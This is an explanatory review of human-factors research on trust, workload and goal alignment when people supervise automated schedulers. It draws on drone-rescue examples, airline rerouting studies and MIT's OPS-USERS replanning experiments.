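# Operator trust, workload and goal alignment in the supervision of automated schedulers and planners

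## The operator's job, and what trust, workload and goal alignment mean

An automated scheduler, or planner, is software that assigns tasks to vehicles, people or machines and sets a time for each. Airports, railways, factories, satellite operators and people who run teams of unmanned vehicles all have scheduling problems of this kind. Usually a person, called the operator, supervises the software, approves, corrects or redirects its plans, and answers for the result. Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, describe it as a loop in which a person interacts with a computer only intermittently, giving commands and reading feedback, while the computer runs the process itself.

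How well an operator and an automated scheduler work together depends a good deal on how far the operator trusts the scheduler, how much mental work the operator has, and whether the scheduler is optimizing what the operator wants. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare (2013) identified trust, workload and goal alignment as the major problems when people and schedulers work together in real time.

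### An example with four drones

Suppose a rescue service flies four drones over a flooded district. The scheduler proposes a plan for the next half hour: two drones search the eastern streets for stranded people, one searches the western streets, and the fourth goes back to check on a family on a roof. The operator can accept this plan, edit it, or refuse it and leave the drones on their old plan. To edit it, the operator might, for example, add a task ("look at the levee near the pumping station") and ask for a new schedule. Any action that changes the plan is an intervention. Replanning means asking for a new schedule in mid-mission, judging it, and accepting or refusing it. Meanwhile, the operator is also looking at incoming pictures and answering the radio.

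In the version of the job that Clare studied, the operator cannot steer individual drones by hand, and the scheduler cannot change the overall plan without the operator's approval. An operator who dislikes the plans can only respond by guiding the scheduler more, or more skillfully.

### Why schedulers are brittle

Brittleness is the failure of automation in situations its designers did not represent, and it is the main reason for keeping a person in charge. A scheduling algorithm works only with the quantities, goals and constraints that its designers thought important enough to include. Clare explains brittleness by noting that the real world, the engineer's model of it that the software uses, and the operator's mental model can each differ from the others.

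In the flood, the engineer's model might contain streets, drones and batteries but no levees. The software then cannot account for a cracked levee, however long it searches. The operator can be wrong too, and will make the plan worse by editing it in the belief that everyone has left a street when people are still there. The operator may also misunderstand the software. Some planners look only a fixed time ahead to keep the computation manageable. If this one looks ten minutes ahead, it may send a drone somewhere from which it cannot get home in fifteen minutes, while the operator assumes the software has accounted for the battery.

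An intervention therefore helps only where the operator knows something that the engineer's model lacks. It can be hard to tell when this is the case. Clare notes that scheduling problems of this sort are NP-hard, meaning nobody knows an exact method that stays fast as the problem grows, so the software often produces a decent plan instead of the best one. An odd-looking plan may result from a fact missing from the model or a shortcut in the search, or it may be a good plan that the operator has not thought of.

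### Trust and reliance

Clare takes the definition of trust from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". The flood operator is uncertain because nobody can check every route in the time available, and vulnerable because people may die if the plan is bad.

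Reliance is what the operator does with the scheduler's output. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior, so an operator may trust the scheduler and still not use it because setting it up would take too long for the job.

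Accepting a bad output is also not, by itself, proof of overtrust. In March 2003 a Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet in friendly airspace. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, treat the loss as a result of operators trusting the targeting system. But crews typically left the Patriot in automatic mode, which gave them about 15 seconds to veto a launch. Cummings and colleagues consider that too short to rule out a false target or to establish by other means whether an aircraft is friendly, so an operator with grave doubts might have let the same launch go ahead.

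Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation: performance (how well it has done so far), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A flood operator can see the scheduler's performance, at least roughly, but its process is mostly hidden.

### Calibration, automation bias and inertia

Trust calibration means matching trust to what the automation can do in a given situation. Lee and See plot trust on the vertical axis of a graph and the automation's capability on the horizontal axis, with calibrated trust along the diagonal. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and can lead people to use automation where it is unfit. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Undertrust, which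 Lee and See call "distrust", lies below the diagonal and can lead people to reject automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automatic controllers.

One level of trust for the whole tool is rarely enough. The flood scheduler may be excellent at dividing up streets but poor at estimating batteries, or good only in calm weather. Lee and See call trust specific when it follows such differences between functions and moments. Cancro and colleagues go further and treat calibration as a decision to accept or override each recommendation. They point out that a supervisor cannot tell from 99% accuracy in testing whether the present case is the one in a hundred that the software gets wrong.

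A trusting temperament is different from trust in a particular machine. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a complacency scale caught more of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant (53.4%, against 18.7% for the rest), although one would expect them to catch fewer. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further study, that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the machine.

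Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's solution as correct and so ignore evidence against it, or never look for any. A flood operator shows this bias if he sees water coming through the levee on one screen but approves a plan on the other that ignores it. Clare says overtrust can lead to automation bias. Cancro and colleagues contrast it with algorithm aversion, where people immediately override the machine and use their own judgment.

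Trust also changes slowly. Clare, drawing on experiments from the early 1990s onward, writes that an error does not necessarily lower trust immediately, and that trust can be slow to return after a severe failure. Because calibration lags, an operator may overtrust a scheduler for a while after it gets worse, and may keep correcting plans that need no correction after it recovers.

### How researchers measure trust

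Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. The most widely used trust questionnaire, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, has 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". People usually rate each one from 1 to 7.

The questionnaire by Jian and colleagues is used more widely than its testing justifies. Expert reviewers for *Trust in Automation* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for research on people and robots, object that Jian and colleagues tested single words, did not report how they turned the words into statements, and may never have tested the statements. In *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found evidence that the questionnaire skews toward positive ratings, which makes a moderately high score hard to interpret.

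Newer results for the questionnaire are more favorable. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports two studies, each with 270 people who read short descriptions of AI applications such as a self-driving car. Some descriptions had the system performing well or acting with integrity, while others had it doing the opposite, and questionnaire scores differed clearly between the two. Statistical models that included the trust scores explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intention to use the system. However, participants only read about the systems, and intending to use a system is not the same as relying on it.

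The twelve-item questionnaire is too long to give during a mission, so researchers usually give it at the end. To track how trust changes during the mission, many use a single-item probe, which asks one question at intervals, such as "How much do you trust the scheduler right now?" These probes are quick, but researchers word them differently and seldom validate them, so results are hard to compare across studies. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item short form as a compromise. None of these measures can detect overtrust unless someone also measures how good the scheduler is.

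### Workload

Workload is the mental demand that tasks place on the operator. The National Academies' *Flight to the Future* (1997), a book on air traffic control, says that the term is easy to understand intuitively but has been hard to define precisely. Different authors use it to mean the demands of the task, the person's effort or the person's performance, and the common measures of workload have the same ambiguity.

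Experimenters often measure workload subjectively with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands along with their own performance, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in afterwards, so their ratings reflect the whole session. Experimenters can also add a small secondary task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on, and time the response. A slow response suggests that the main job leaves little attention to spare.

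Utilization is the share of mission time that the operator is busy with tasks. An operator who works for 14 minutes of a 20-minute mission has a utilization of 70%, and performance tends to fall above that level. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control Task*, trace this finding to a 1978 study by Schmidt, who modeled air traffic controllers as a queue and found that the average delay to a task rose rapidly as utilization went from 65% to 75%. Cummings and Guerlain found that performance declined similarly above 70% when people redirected cruise missiles in flight. The same pattern appeared in an experiment with operators who used planning algorithms to control several aircraft.

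Queueing theory makes the pattern unsurprising. In the simplest textbook queue, where tasks arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait before the operator starts on a task is

wait = average task length × u / (1 − u)

where u is utilization. For tasks that take 20 seconds on average, the wait is 20 seconds at 50% utilization, about 47 seconds at 70% and 180 seconds at 90%. The curve steepens all the way and has no corner at 70%, so the figure is best taken as a rule of thumb. In their own experiment, a simplified air traffic task with 28 participants, Lee and colleagues found no sudden drop either. The chance of an error rose roughly in a straight line, from about 28% at one-third utilization to about 36% at 90%.

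Utilization does not show how an operator's busy time is spread out. Fourteen busy minutes could be one long stretch or dozens of short ones. Lee and colleagues suspected that this would matter, but in their test, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds, the pattern made no significant difference to errors. Utilization also does not distinguish between noticing a problem, thinking about it and typing in the answer, or reflect problems that the operator has failed to notice.

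Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, show how much that omission can cost. An older formula gives the number of vehicles one person can handle as

vehicles = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to correct it. If neglect time is nine minutes and interaction time is one minute, one operator can supervise an estimated ten vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell add to interaction time the minutes a vehicle spends waiting because the operator is busy with another vehicle or has not noticed the problem. A one-minute wait lowers the estimate to five and a half vehicles. In their simulation, waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%. The largest part of that reduction came from loss of situation awareness, which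 is the operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what comes next. The operator may be idle during such a wait, so utilization can look acceptable while a vehicle needs attention.

In an experiment with 74 participants, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that busy operators keep vehicles waiting longer (*Modeling workload impact in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*). But too little work can also harm performance, since bored people grow complacent and lose track of the situation. Cummings and colleagues draw the relation between workload and performance as an arch that peaks at moderate workload, and say the position of the peak depends on factors including the task and the operator's training and experience.

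### Goal alignment

Goal alignment is the match between what the scheduler optimizes and what the operator wants at that moment. A scheduler compares plans with an objective function, a formula that gives each plan a score. Let the flood scheduler use

score = square kilometers searched + 2 × roofs revisited

Plan A searches 12 square kilometers and revisits one roof, while Plan B searches 9 and revisits two. The software gives each square kilometer 1 point and each visit 2, so Plan A scores 14, Plan B scores 13, and the software proposes Plan A. The operator then hears by radio that two families on roofs are in danger, and judges a visit to be worth 4 square kilometers of searching. With a weight of 4, Plan A scores 16 and Plan B scores 17. The software's weight of 2 no longer matches what the operator values, even though its arithmetic is correct and its map may be perfect.

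This kind of misalignment overlaps with brittleness, because anything designers leave out of the model is also missing from the formula. The two need different remedies, though, because letting operators change the weights would fix the problem with the roofs but would not help with a levee that the software cannot represent.

Clare's other form of misalignment concerns time. The operator may want to settle for a good-enough plan, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, while the software keeps searching for the best one. If a drone has just failed and the other three need orders, a workable plan in five seconds is more useful than a slightly better one in a minute.

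Trust also depends on goals, because Lee and See define it by reference to what the person is trying to achieve. A scheduler can be entirely reliable by its own formula, but an operator who wants something else is still well calibrated in trusting it little.

### How the three affect one another

Clare argues that trust, workload and goal alignment affect one another in feedback loops, which the thesis models with equations in a simulation. If the flood scheduler keeps sending drones to search new streets when the operator wants them over the roofs, its plans look poor, so the operator trusts it less and starts replanning every minute or so. Workload rises because each new schedule takes time to read and judge. An overloaded operator notices less, makes worse edits and may blame the scheduler for the results, which lowers trust further and leads to more replanning. An operator who trusts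 the scheduler too much may seldom intervene, have little to do and stop following the mission closely, and then be slow to notice that the goals have changed but the plan has not.

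## Flight-rerouting tools for pilots and dispatchers

Airliners often change route in flight, for example when a storm drifts into the planned path, an airport closes or a passenger falls ill. The pilots agree on a new route with air traffic control and with the airline's dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Software can help by searching for routes. Its designers have to decide whether it should show a route as soon as it detects a problem, wait for the pilot to ask, or only calculate the fuel and times for routes that the pilot draws.

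### Three versions of one tool

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared these three options in a study of 30 airline pilots, who had flown commercial aircraft for an average of 9,300 hours. The pilots used the Flight-Planning Test Bed, a program that showed the aircraft on a map with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It calculated fuel, arrival time and the most economical altitudes for up to four routes at a time.

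Ten pilots used each version. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking from one navigation point to the next. The on-request version added a search function that found the shortest route within the limits the pilot set for turbulence and rain. The automatic version had both functions and also suggested a route when the case loaded, based on default limits of no turbulence and no rain. The instructions said that pilots could accept the suggestion, keep the original route or develop their own.

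All 30 pilots worked through the same four cases in the same order. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the computer's route. For the Joliet and New Orleans flights, the number is of pilots who went around the storm on the same side as the computer's route.

| Flight | Computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | close to the north side of a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
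| Oakland to Joliet | north of a storm, with tailwinds | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | east, between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | north of a storm that was drifting north-east | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Layton and colleagues picked the San Antonio case because the program did badly on it. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it counted the gap between the two storms as clear. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have grown together with the aircraft between them. A western route was safer but had some turbulence, so the program would suggest it only if the pilot relaxed the turbulence limits.

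In the sketching version, 10% of the pilots chose the poor eastern route, compared with 30% in the on-request version and 40% in the automatic version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route. That ratio compares four pilots using the automatic version with one using the sketching version. If the two versions made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 15% of the time. The Portland case provides stronger evidence that the tool's design changed what pilots did, because the differences between the groups are too large to attribute to chance.

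The computer's suggestions also had benefits, since some sketching pilots chose inefficient routes. On the flight to Joliet, four of them went south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never opened the wind display. On the San Antonio flight, one sketching pilot went east around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Later research found the same trade-off in other kinds of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) call this the "lumberjack effect" in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works as intended, but makes performance worse when it does not. They were replying to critics who doubt that the effect applies in complex real-world settings.

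### How a suggestion changes the search

In the Portland case, everyone routed the flight north of the storm, but most of the sketching pilots stayed farther from it. The sketching pilots had to build the route one leg at a time. At one navigation point, they zoomed in on the map to decide whether to continue past the storm or turn early toward the destination. They could see that the early turn passed close to the forecast storm, and some asked what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Nearly all the pilots with a computer-generated route viewed the whole route on the national map, where it seemed fine. Six of the ten sketching pilots worked out more than one route in detail, compared with one pilot in each of the other groups.

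A ready-made route narrowed the search in the Portland case but not in the San Antonio case. There, nine of the ten pilots in the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching version and three in the on-request version. The problem arose when the pilots in the automatic version compared the routes. Several drew up the western route, rejected it only because of moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight, and took the eastern route because it was the one left. They had looked for faults in their own alternative, but there was no sign that they had asked how the computer's route would fare if the forecast was wrong. In the debriefing, one of them said he would prefer the western route.

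The psychologist Amos Tversky called this way of choosing "elimination by aspects", in which people drop an option because it fails on one criterion, without weighing it as a whole. Pilots can do this without any advice. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route picked each next point separately, and so never compared east with west. The automatic version added a default to fall back on. Its limit of no turbulence may also have made the western route look like a failure, although Layton and colleagues did not test this.

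Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for what happened, since a designer can't learn from it what to change. They suggest the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm, so the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn about routes that pass close to a developing storm. They caution that people may then fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one.

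### Effort, deference and timing

The pilots may have been saving themselves work. This fits the Portland case, where most pilots with a computer-generated route checked it briefly and accepted it. It fits the San Antonio case less well, because pilots with the automatic version explored more than anyone else. Some pilots in the on-request group, which tended to look at the least information, may still have been saving effort.

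Deference to the computer could also have been reasonable. Before the San Antonio case, the computer had given pilots good advice on two flights, and nobody had told them that it ignored uncertainty in the forecast. But they knew how volatile thunderstorms are, so a pilot who deferred sensibly might have trusted the computer on fuel and distance while checking its route against the storms himself. The experiment cannot show how much deference mattered, because the order of cases was fixed and Layton and colleagues report no ratings of trust.

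The effect of timing is harder to isolate. Pilots made almost the same choices with the automatic and on-request versions, both in the Portland case (nine pilots per version) and in the San Antonio case (four and three pilots, respectively). Pilots with the on-request version could ask for a route after only a brief look at the weather, so their suggestions often came early too. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of having a computer-generated route than about the effect of when it appears. A better test of timing would withhold the route from some pilots until they had chosen their own.

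Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both groups. They concluded that a recommendation seen early in a person's own evaluation of a problem can affect how the person reads the situation and judges the alternatives. When brittle software gives poor advice, this can push people strongly toward a poor decision. This suggests that a person in charge is a weaker safeguard when they see the software's answer first.

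### A newer test with German airline pilots

In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) name the work by Smith and colleagues as the closest forerunner of their own experiment. In that experiment, 32 professional pilots had to choose an alternate airport in a flight simulator when something went wrong. Eight pilots used each of four versions of a tablet tool. The plain version listed nearby airports with their weather, runways and distances. The recommendation version ranked the airports and marked up to three as advisable once an emergency began. The continuous version highlighted possible problems at nearby airports in yellow or red, during normal flight as well as in emergencies, but gave no recommendations. The combined version showed these highlights during normal flight and added recommendations in an emergency.

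In the scenario with poor advice, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the tool recommended Hanover. Hanover is Hamburg's usual alternate, but many other flights would be diverting there too, and the tool did not account for traffic. The researchers told any pilot who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of room. Six of the eight pilots with the recommendation version chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight with the plain version. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small.

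Four of the eight pilots with the continuous version also chose Hanover, even though the tool had not recommended it. The tool highlighted Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots with the plain version saw the same information without the color and dismissed it as harmless. Several pilots with highlights also judged it harmless but found the red hard to ignore. One who was drawn toward Hanover said that red "doesn't look so good". The increase in Hanover choices over the plain version was not statistically significant here, but the pilots' remarks suggest that a tool can bias how people read the evidence without recommending anything.

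Reasonable deference explains less in this experiment, because Zhang and colleagues told pilots beforehand that the tool's advice was based only on the information in its table, which did not include traffic. The first scenario was meant to build trust by having the tool give good advice on an engine failure, but that gave pilots no reason to expect it to account for traffic. Saving time does not explain the result either. The pilots were under no time pressure in the Hamburg scenario, and those with recommendations took about as long to decide as those without.

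Pilots' agreement with the tool can't be called overreliance without a comparison with pilots who had the plain version. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and the European mainland, and the tool recommended Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected resistance because pilots in an earlier focus group had preferred to stay in Europe. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain version. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and the pilots would have chosen it anyway.

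The combined version is the closest to a test of timing, because its users had already been studying the airports when the recommendation appeared. Three of the eight chose Hanover, compared with six of the eight who had only the recommendation. A gap that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in six. Their preparation also helped them little in this scenario, because most had been planning for an emergency that required a quick landing. Another clue is that the two pilots in the recommendation-only group who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and started with their own ideas.

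Zhang and colleagues cite other experiments in which people saw the computer's answer only after making an initial decision. This reduced overreliance, but people disliked it. Most research of this kind has used simple tasks and non-expert participants. Some of the airline pilots proposed the same arrangement. One compared it to how a captain should keep quiet about a preferred airport until the first officer has named one, so that the second opinion is independent.

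Airlines already use rerouting software that gives early advice. Time magazine describes Flyways, made by Airspace Intelligence, as able to spot weather threats before people do, so a dispatcher may learn of a problem and a possible solution at almost the same time. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions during a six-month trial at Alaska Airlines that began in mid-2020, according to Aerospace America. They did not accept every suggestion, but the rate does not show how good the accepted and refused suggestions were. Many suggestions may also have been easy to pass over, such as a small change that would save a few minutes on a workable route.

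### NASA's diversion planner

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner recommends airports when a flight has to divert. It scores each airport on factors such as weather, fuel, distance, runway and medical facilities, and combines the scores into a ranking. Early versions showed users little about how they ranked airports. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (2017), Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested a version that displayed the factors in familiar units and let the user change the weight of each one.

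In a medical emergency, for example, the planner gave extra weight to hospitals and arrival time. It recommended Cheyenne, where a trauma center was three nautical miles from the airport, over Denver, which was closer to the aircraft but farther from a trauma center. An operator who thought landing sooner mattered more could raise the weight on arrival time and rerun the ranking.

Four dispatchers and two pilots each monitored up to 30 simulated flights from a ground station. After about three and a half hours of training, each person worked one 50-minute session with the new features and one without, and had to handle about six diversions in each. The features were the table of factors, the adjustable weights and an electronic checklist that divided the tasks between operator and software. Half the participants started with the features and half without. Afterwards, participants rated several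 statements from 1 to 9.

| Average rating | With features | Without | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard, time-limited task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |
| Its recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Confident that its recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Confident that own chosen diversions were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |

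All five averages rose, but only the participants' confidence in their own choices rose significantly. They were still reluctant to let the planner decide for them, and one said it "needs some TLC to be trusted". Brandt and colleagues also asked which version was better at reducing workload, on a scale from 1 (the version without the features) to 9 (the version with them). The average was 8.33, which is a clear preference, but the question did not measure how hard people worked in either session.

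Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that six people are too few to detect moderate differences, and they ran the study mainly to demonstrate the features and gather feedback. The features were tested together, so the ratings do not show which of them helped. The ratings also do not show whether the diversions were any better, so it is unclear whether the extra confidence was deserved. The study did not test timing, because in both sessions the planner produced its ranking, along with a window that gave some of its reasons, when the operator requested it.

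Adjustable weights cannot add a factor that the planner lacks, such as the levee missing from the flood scheduler's model. The pilots in the San Antonio case could change the limits on turbulence and rain, but no setting made the computer allow for error in the forecast, and four of the ten pilots in the automatic version still took the poor route. Changing the criteria can also give false reassurance. Some pilots in Zhang and colleagues' study edited the tool's criteria because it had not recommended the airport they favored. When that airport then appeared among the recommendations, they took this as confirmation, although they had changed the criteria to get that result.

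## How often to ask one operator to approve a new plan

The pilots and dispatchers in the rerouting studies dealt with one problem at a time, but a scheduler for a team of unmanned vehicles can produce a new plan every few seconds. Reviewing every plan leaves the operator little time for other work, but if the operator reviews too few, the vehicles keep following an outdated plan. Researchers at MIT ran several experiments on how often the software should ask the operator to approve a new plan.

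### The OPS-USERS testbed

They used OPS-USERS (Onboard Planning System for UxVs Supporting Expeditionary Reconnaissance and Surveillance), a simulator in which one operator supervises a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, a boat and an armed drone. The vehicles search a map for hidden, moving targets, track the ones they find, and destroy the hostile ones.

The scheduler is decentralized, so each vehicle carries its own copy of the planning software. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes how the vehicles divide up tasks by auction. Each vehicle bids the amount a task would add to the score of its own plan. The vehicles compare bids, the highest bidder takes the task, and the process repeats until no two vehicles hold the same task. With four vehicles and ten tasks, this takes less than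 a second. The operator decides which tasks go on the task list but not which vehicle does them. If the operator does nothing, the vehicles carry on with the last approved list.

The software is brittle in a way the operator can help with. Each vehicle looks only four waypoints ahead because the computation needed to plan a search path grows exponentially with the path's length. A vehicle may therefore keep searching nearby and neglect a distant corner where targets are more likely to be.

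Two tasks belong to the operator alone: identifying each target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and approving weapon launches. The operator also answers text messages from a command center. Clare lists four kinds of intervention by which the operator can change what the vehicles do:

- creating a search task, which sends a vehicle to a chosen part of the map
- replanning, by asking for a new schedule and deciding whether to approve it
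- making a "what-if" assignment, which tries to force one particular task into the schedule
- changing the objective function, which the designers added after the first experiment below (the next section covers its effects).

Replanning opens a screen called the Schedule Comparison Tool, which shows the current schedule, the software's proposal and a working copy as three shapes side by side. Each shape fills with more color as the vehicles search more area and do a larger share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks, so the fullest shape is the best plan by these measures. The operator can try out an assignment by dragging a task into the working copy, but the task pops back out if the vehicles lack the time or fuel for it.

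### Prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds

Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, varied how often the software, OPS-USERS, prompted operators to look at a new plan. OPS-USERS can typically find a plan that it scores as an improvement every ten seconds. The experimenters held these plans back and released one every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, when a button turned green and a sound played. After about half an hour of training, 31 people each flew three 10-minute missions, one at each interval, in varying order. They were told to review the new plan at each prompt, but they could also replan whenever they liked.

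Rapid replanning raised workload and worsened overall system performance. In surveys after the missions, about 35% of participants expressed frustration with the planner.

A statistical clustering showed that only nine of the 31 participants, termed "consenters", had followed the prompts. The other 22 were "dissenters", who essentially ignored the prompts, or "mixed consenters", who followed them some of the time. Consenters performed better than the rest. They also played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes toward unmanned vehicles.

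Consenters followed the prompts on when to replan, but they still changed about 30% of the plans they reviewed. Dissenters did not necessarily replan less often. Cummings, Clare and Hart warn about operators who ignore the prompts and replan rapidly on their own, which adds to their workload and keeps the vehicles from working at full capacity.

Participants' own behavior determined which group they were in, so the experiment does not show that following prompts makes someone a better operator. People who play a lot of video games, for example, may be both quicker at this kind of task and more willing to work with the software.

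### How much time the prompts take

Suppose prompts come every *i* seconds and the operator spends *r* seconds on each one. In every two minutes, the time left for everything else is

seconds left = 120 × (1 − r / i)

For illustration, the table is based on an operator who answers every prompt in 15 seconds. The last column shows how much other work the operator can do in two minutes before utilization reaches the rule-of-thumb limit of 70%.

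| Prompt interval | Prompts per two minutes | Seconds replanning | Seconds left | Other work before 70% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 4 | 60 | 60 | 24 seconds |
| 45 seconds | 2.7 | 40 | 80 | 44 seconds |
| 120 seconds | 1 | 15 | 105 | 69 seconds |

At the 30-second interval, the operator can spend 24 seconds of every two minutes identifying targets, approving launches and answering messages before passing the limit. If each review takes 20 seconds instead of 15, only 4 seconds remain. The operator also loses part of each short gap between reviews remembering what they were doing.

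A 2011 study by Clare and Cummings found that rapid replanning can raise workload and lower the system's performance, according to Clare, who later built this effect into a simulation.

The consenters in the 2010 experiment were well below the limit, busy 44% of the time on average, with no significant difference between intervals. If that figure held at the 30-second interval, they spent about 53 seconds of every two minutes on four reviews and all their other work, so each review took less than 13 seconds on average.

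### What frequent replanning does to the vehicles

Cummings, How and colleagues also compared the nine consenters with a "perfectly obedient" operator, played by one person over 27 missions. This operator opened every plan when prompted, accepted it unchanged, usually within half a second, and never created a search task. At every prompting interval, the consenters found over 20% more targets than this operator, and up to 50% more. They also covered up to 30% more area when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but the difference was not significant at 120 seconds. They did no better at tracking targets or destroying hostile ones, which the software already did well. The comparison leaves out the 22 participants who performed worse, so it shows what a good operator can add to the scheduler, and a typical one may add less.

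The vehicles seemed to cover less area when replans came quickly, even with the obedient operator, who had almost nothing to do. Cummings, How and colleagues think this is because the vehicles search when they have no other tasks. They receive tracking and attack tasks only when the operator approves a new plan, so frequent approvals leave them less time to search. If this is right, rapid replanning can harm a search even when the operator has attention to spare. The evidence is tentative because the overall test for an effect of the replanning interval on area covered was not significant.

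In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Maere, Clare and Cummings found that more frequent replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The best interval therefore depends partly on whether destroying or tracking targets matters more in the mission.

### Letting operators set the interval

People differ in how quickly they work, so one option is to let each operator choose how often to be prompted. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave 29 people who had used the simulator before a dial to set the prompt interval from 1 to 360 seconds or turn prompts off. Each flew three 15-minute missions, with the dial starting at 30, 45 or 120 seconds.

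Operators used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but the starting value still strongly influenced their settings. The median operator's average setting was 30 seconds after a 30-second start, 45 after a 45-second start and 93 after a 120-second start. Operators were most likely to change the dial when it started at 120 seconds. Clare and colleagues suggest that waiting two minutes between plans may have bored them, since participants in the 2010 experiment had generally not waited that long either.

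The starting value had no significant effect on how often operators replanned or on their utilization. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to keep their workload steady. This is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group with fixed prompts, and finding no significant difference among 29 people does not prove that their workloads were equal.

In missions that began with prompts every 30 seconds, operators found the fewest targets and the vehicles tracked them for the smallest share of the time. Utilization cannot explain this, because operators were about equally busy whatever the starting interval. Frequent alerts may have broken their concentration even when they did not respond, since they still had to notice each alert and decide to ignore it, which is not counted in utilization.

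### Why operators ignore prompts

An operator who ignores a prompt may distrust the scheduler, be too busy, or have good reason to think a new plan is not worth looking at. The 2010 experiment provides some evidence for each explanation.

Participants who performed poorly also tended to have negative attitudes toward unmanned aircraft, which suggests distrust, though a person can dislike such aircraft in general without distrusting this scheduler. Some of the frustrated participants complained that the software's priorities differed from their own, which is a goal alignment problem.

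Overload is a plausible reason for ignoring the prompts at the 30-second interval, but it doesn't explain well why some people ignored them and then replanned even more often on their own initiative. These people's workload was high at least partly because they ignored the prompts.

An operator could also ignore a prompt out of good judgment. Cummings, How and colleagues point out that planners of this sort rank a new plan above the current one even if it scores only 1% higher, though the operator may be satisfied with the current plan. Reviewing such a small improvement wastes time, and adopting it may redirect vehicles for little gain. But the participants who ignored prompts did worse overall, so good judgment cannot explain most of the ignored prompts unless these participants were worse at the rest of the job.

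Operators can also pay too much attention to a scheduler's advice. In an earlier experiment, described in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four drones that had to strike targets at set times. One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and recommended moving a strike to relieve them. Each recommendation accounted for only one conflict, so following it could create another later. Operators using this version fixated on perfecting the whole schedule when they had more urgent things to do.

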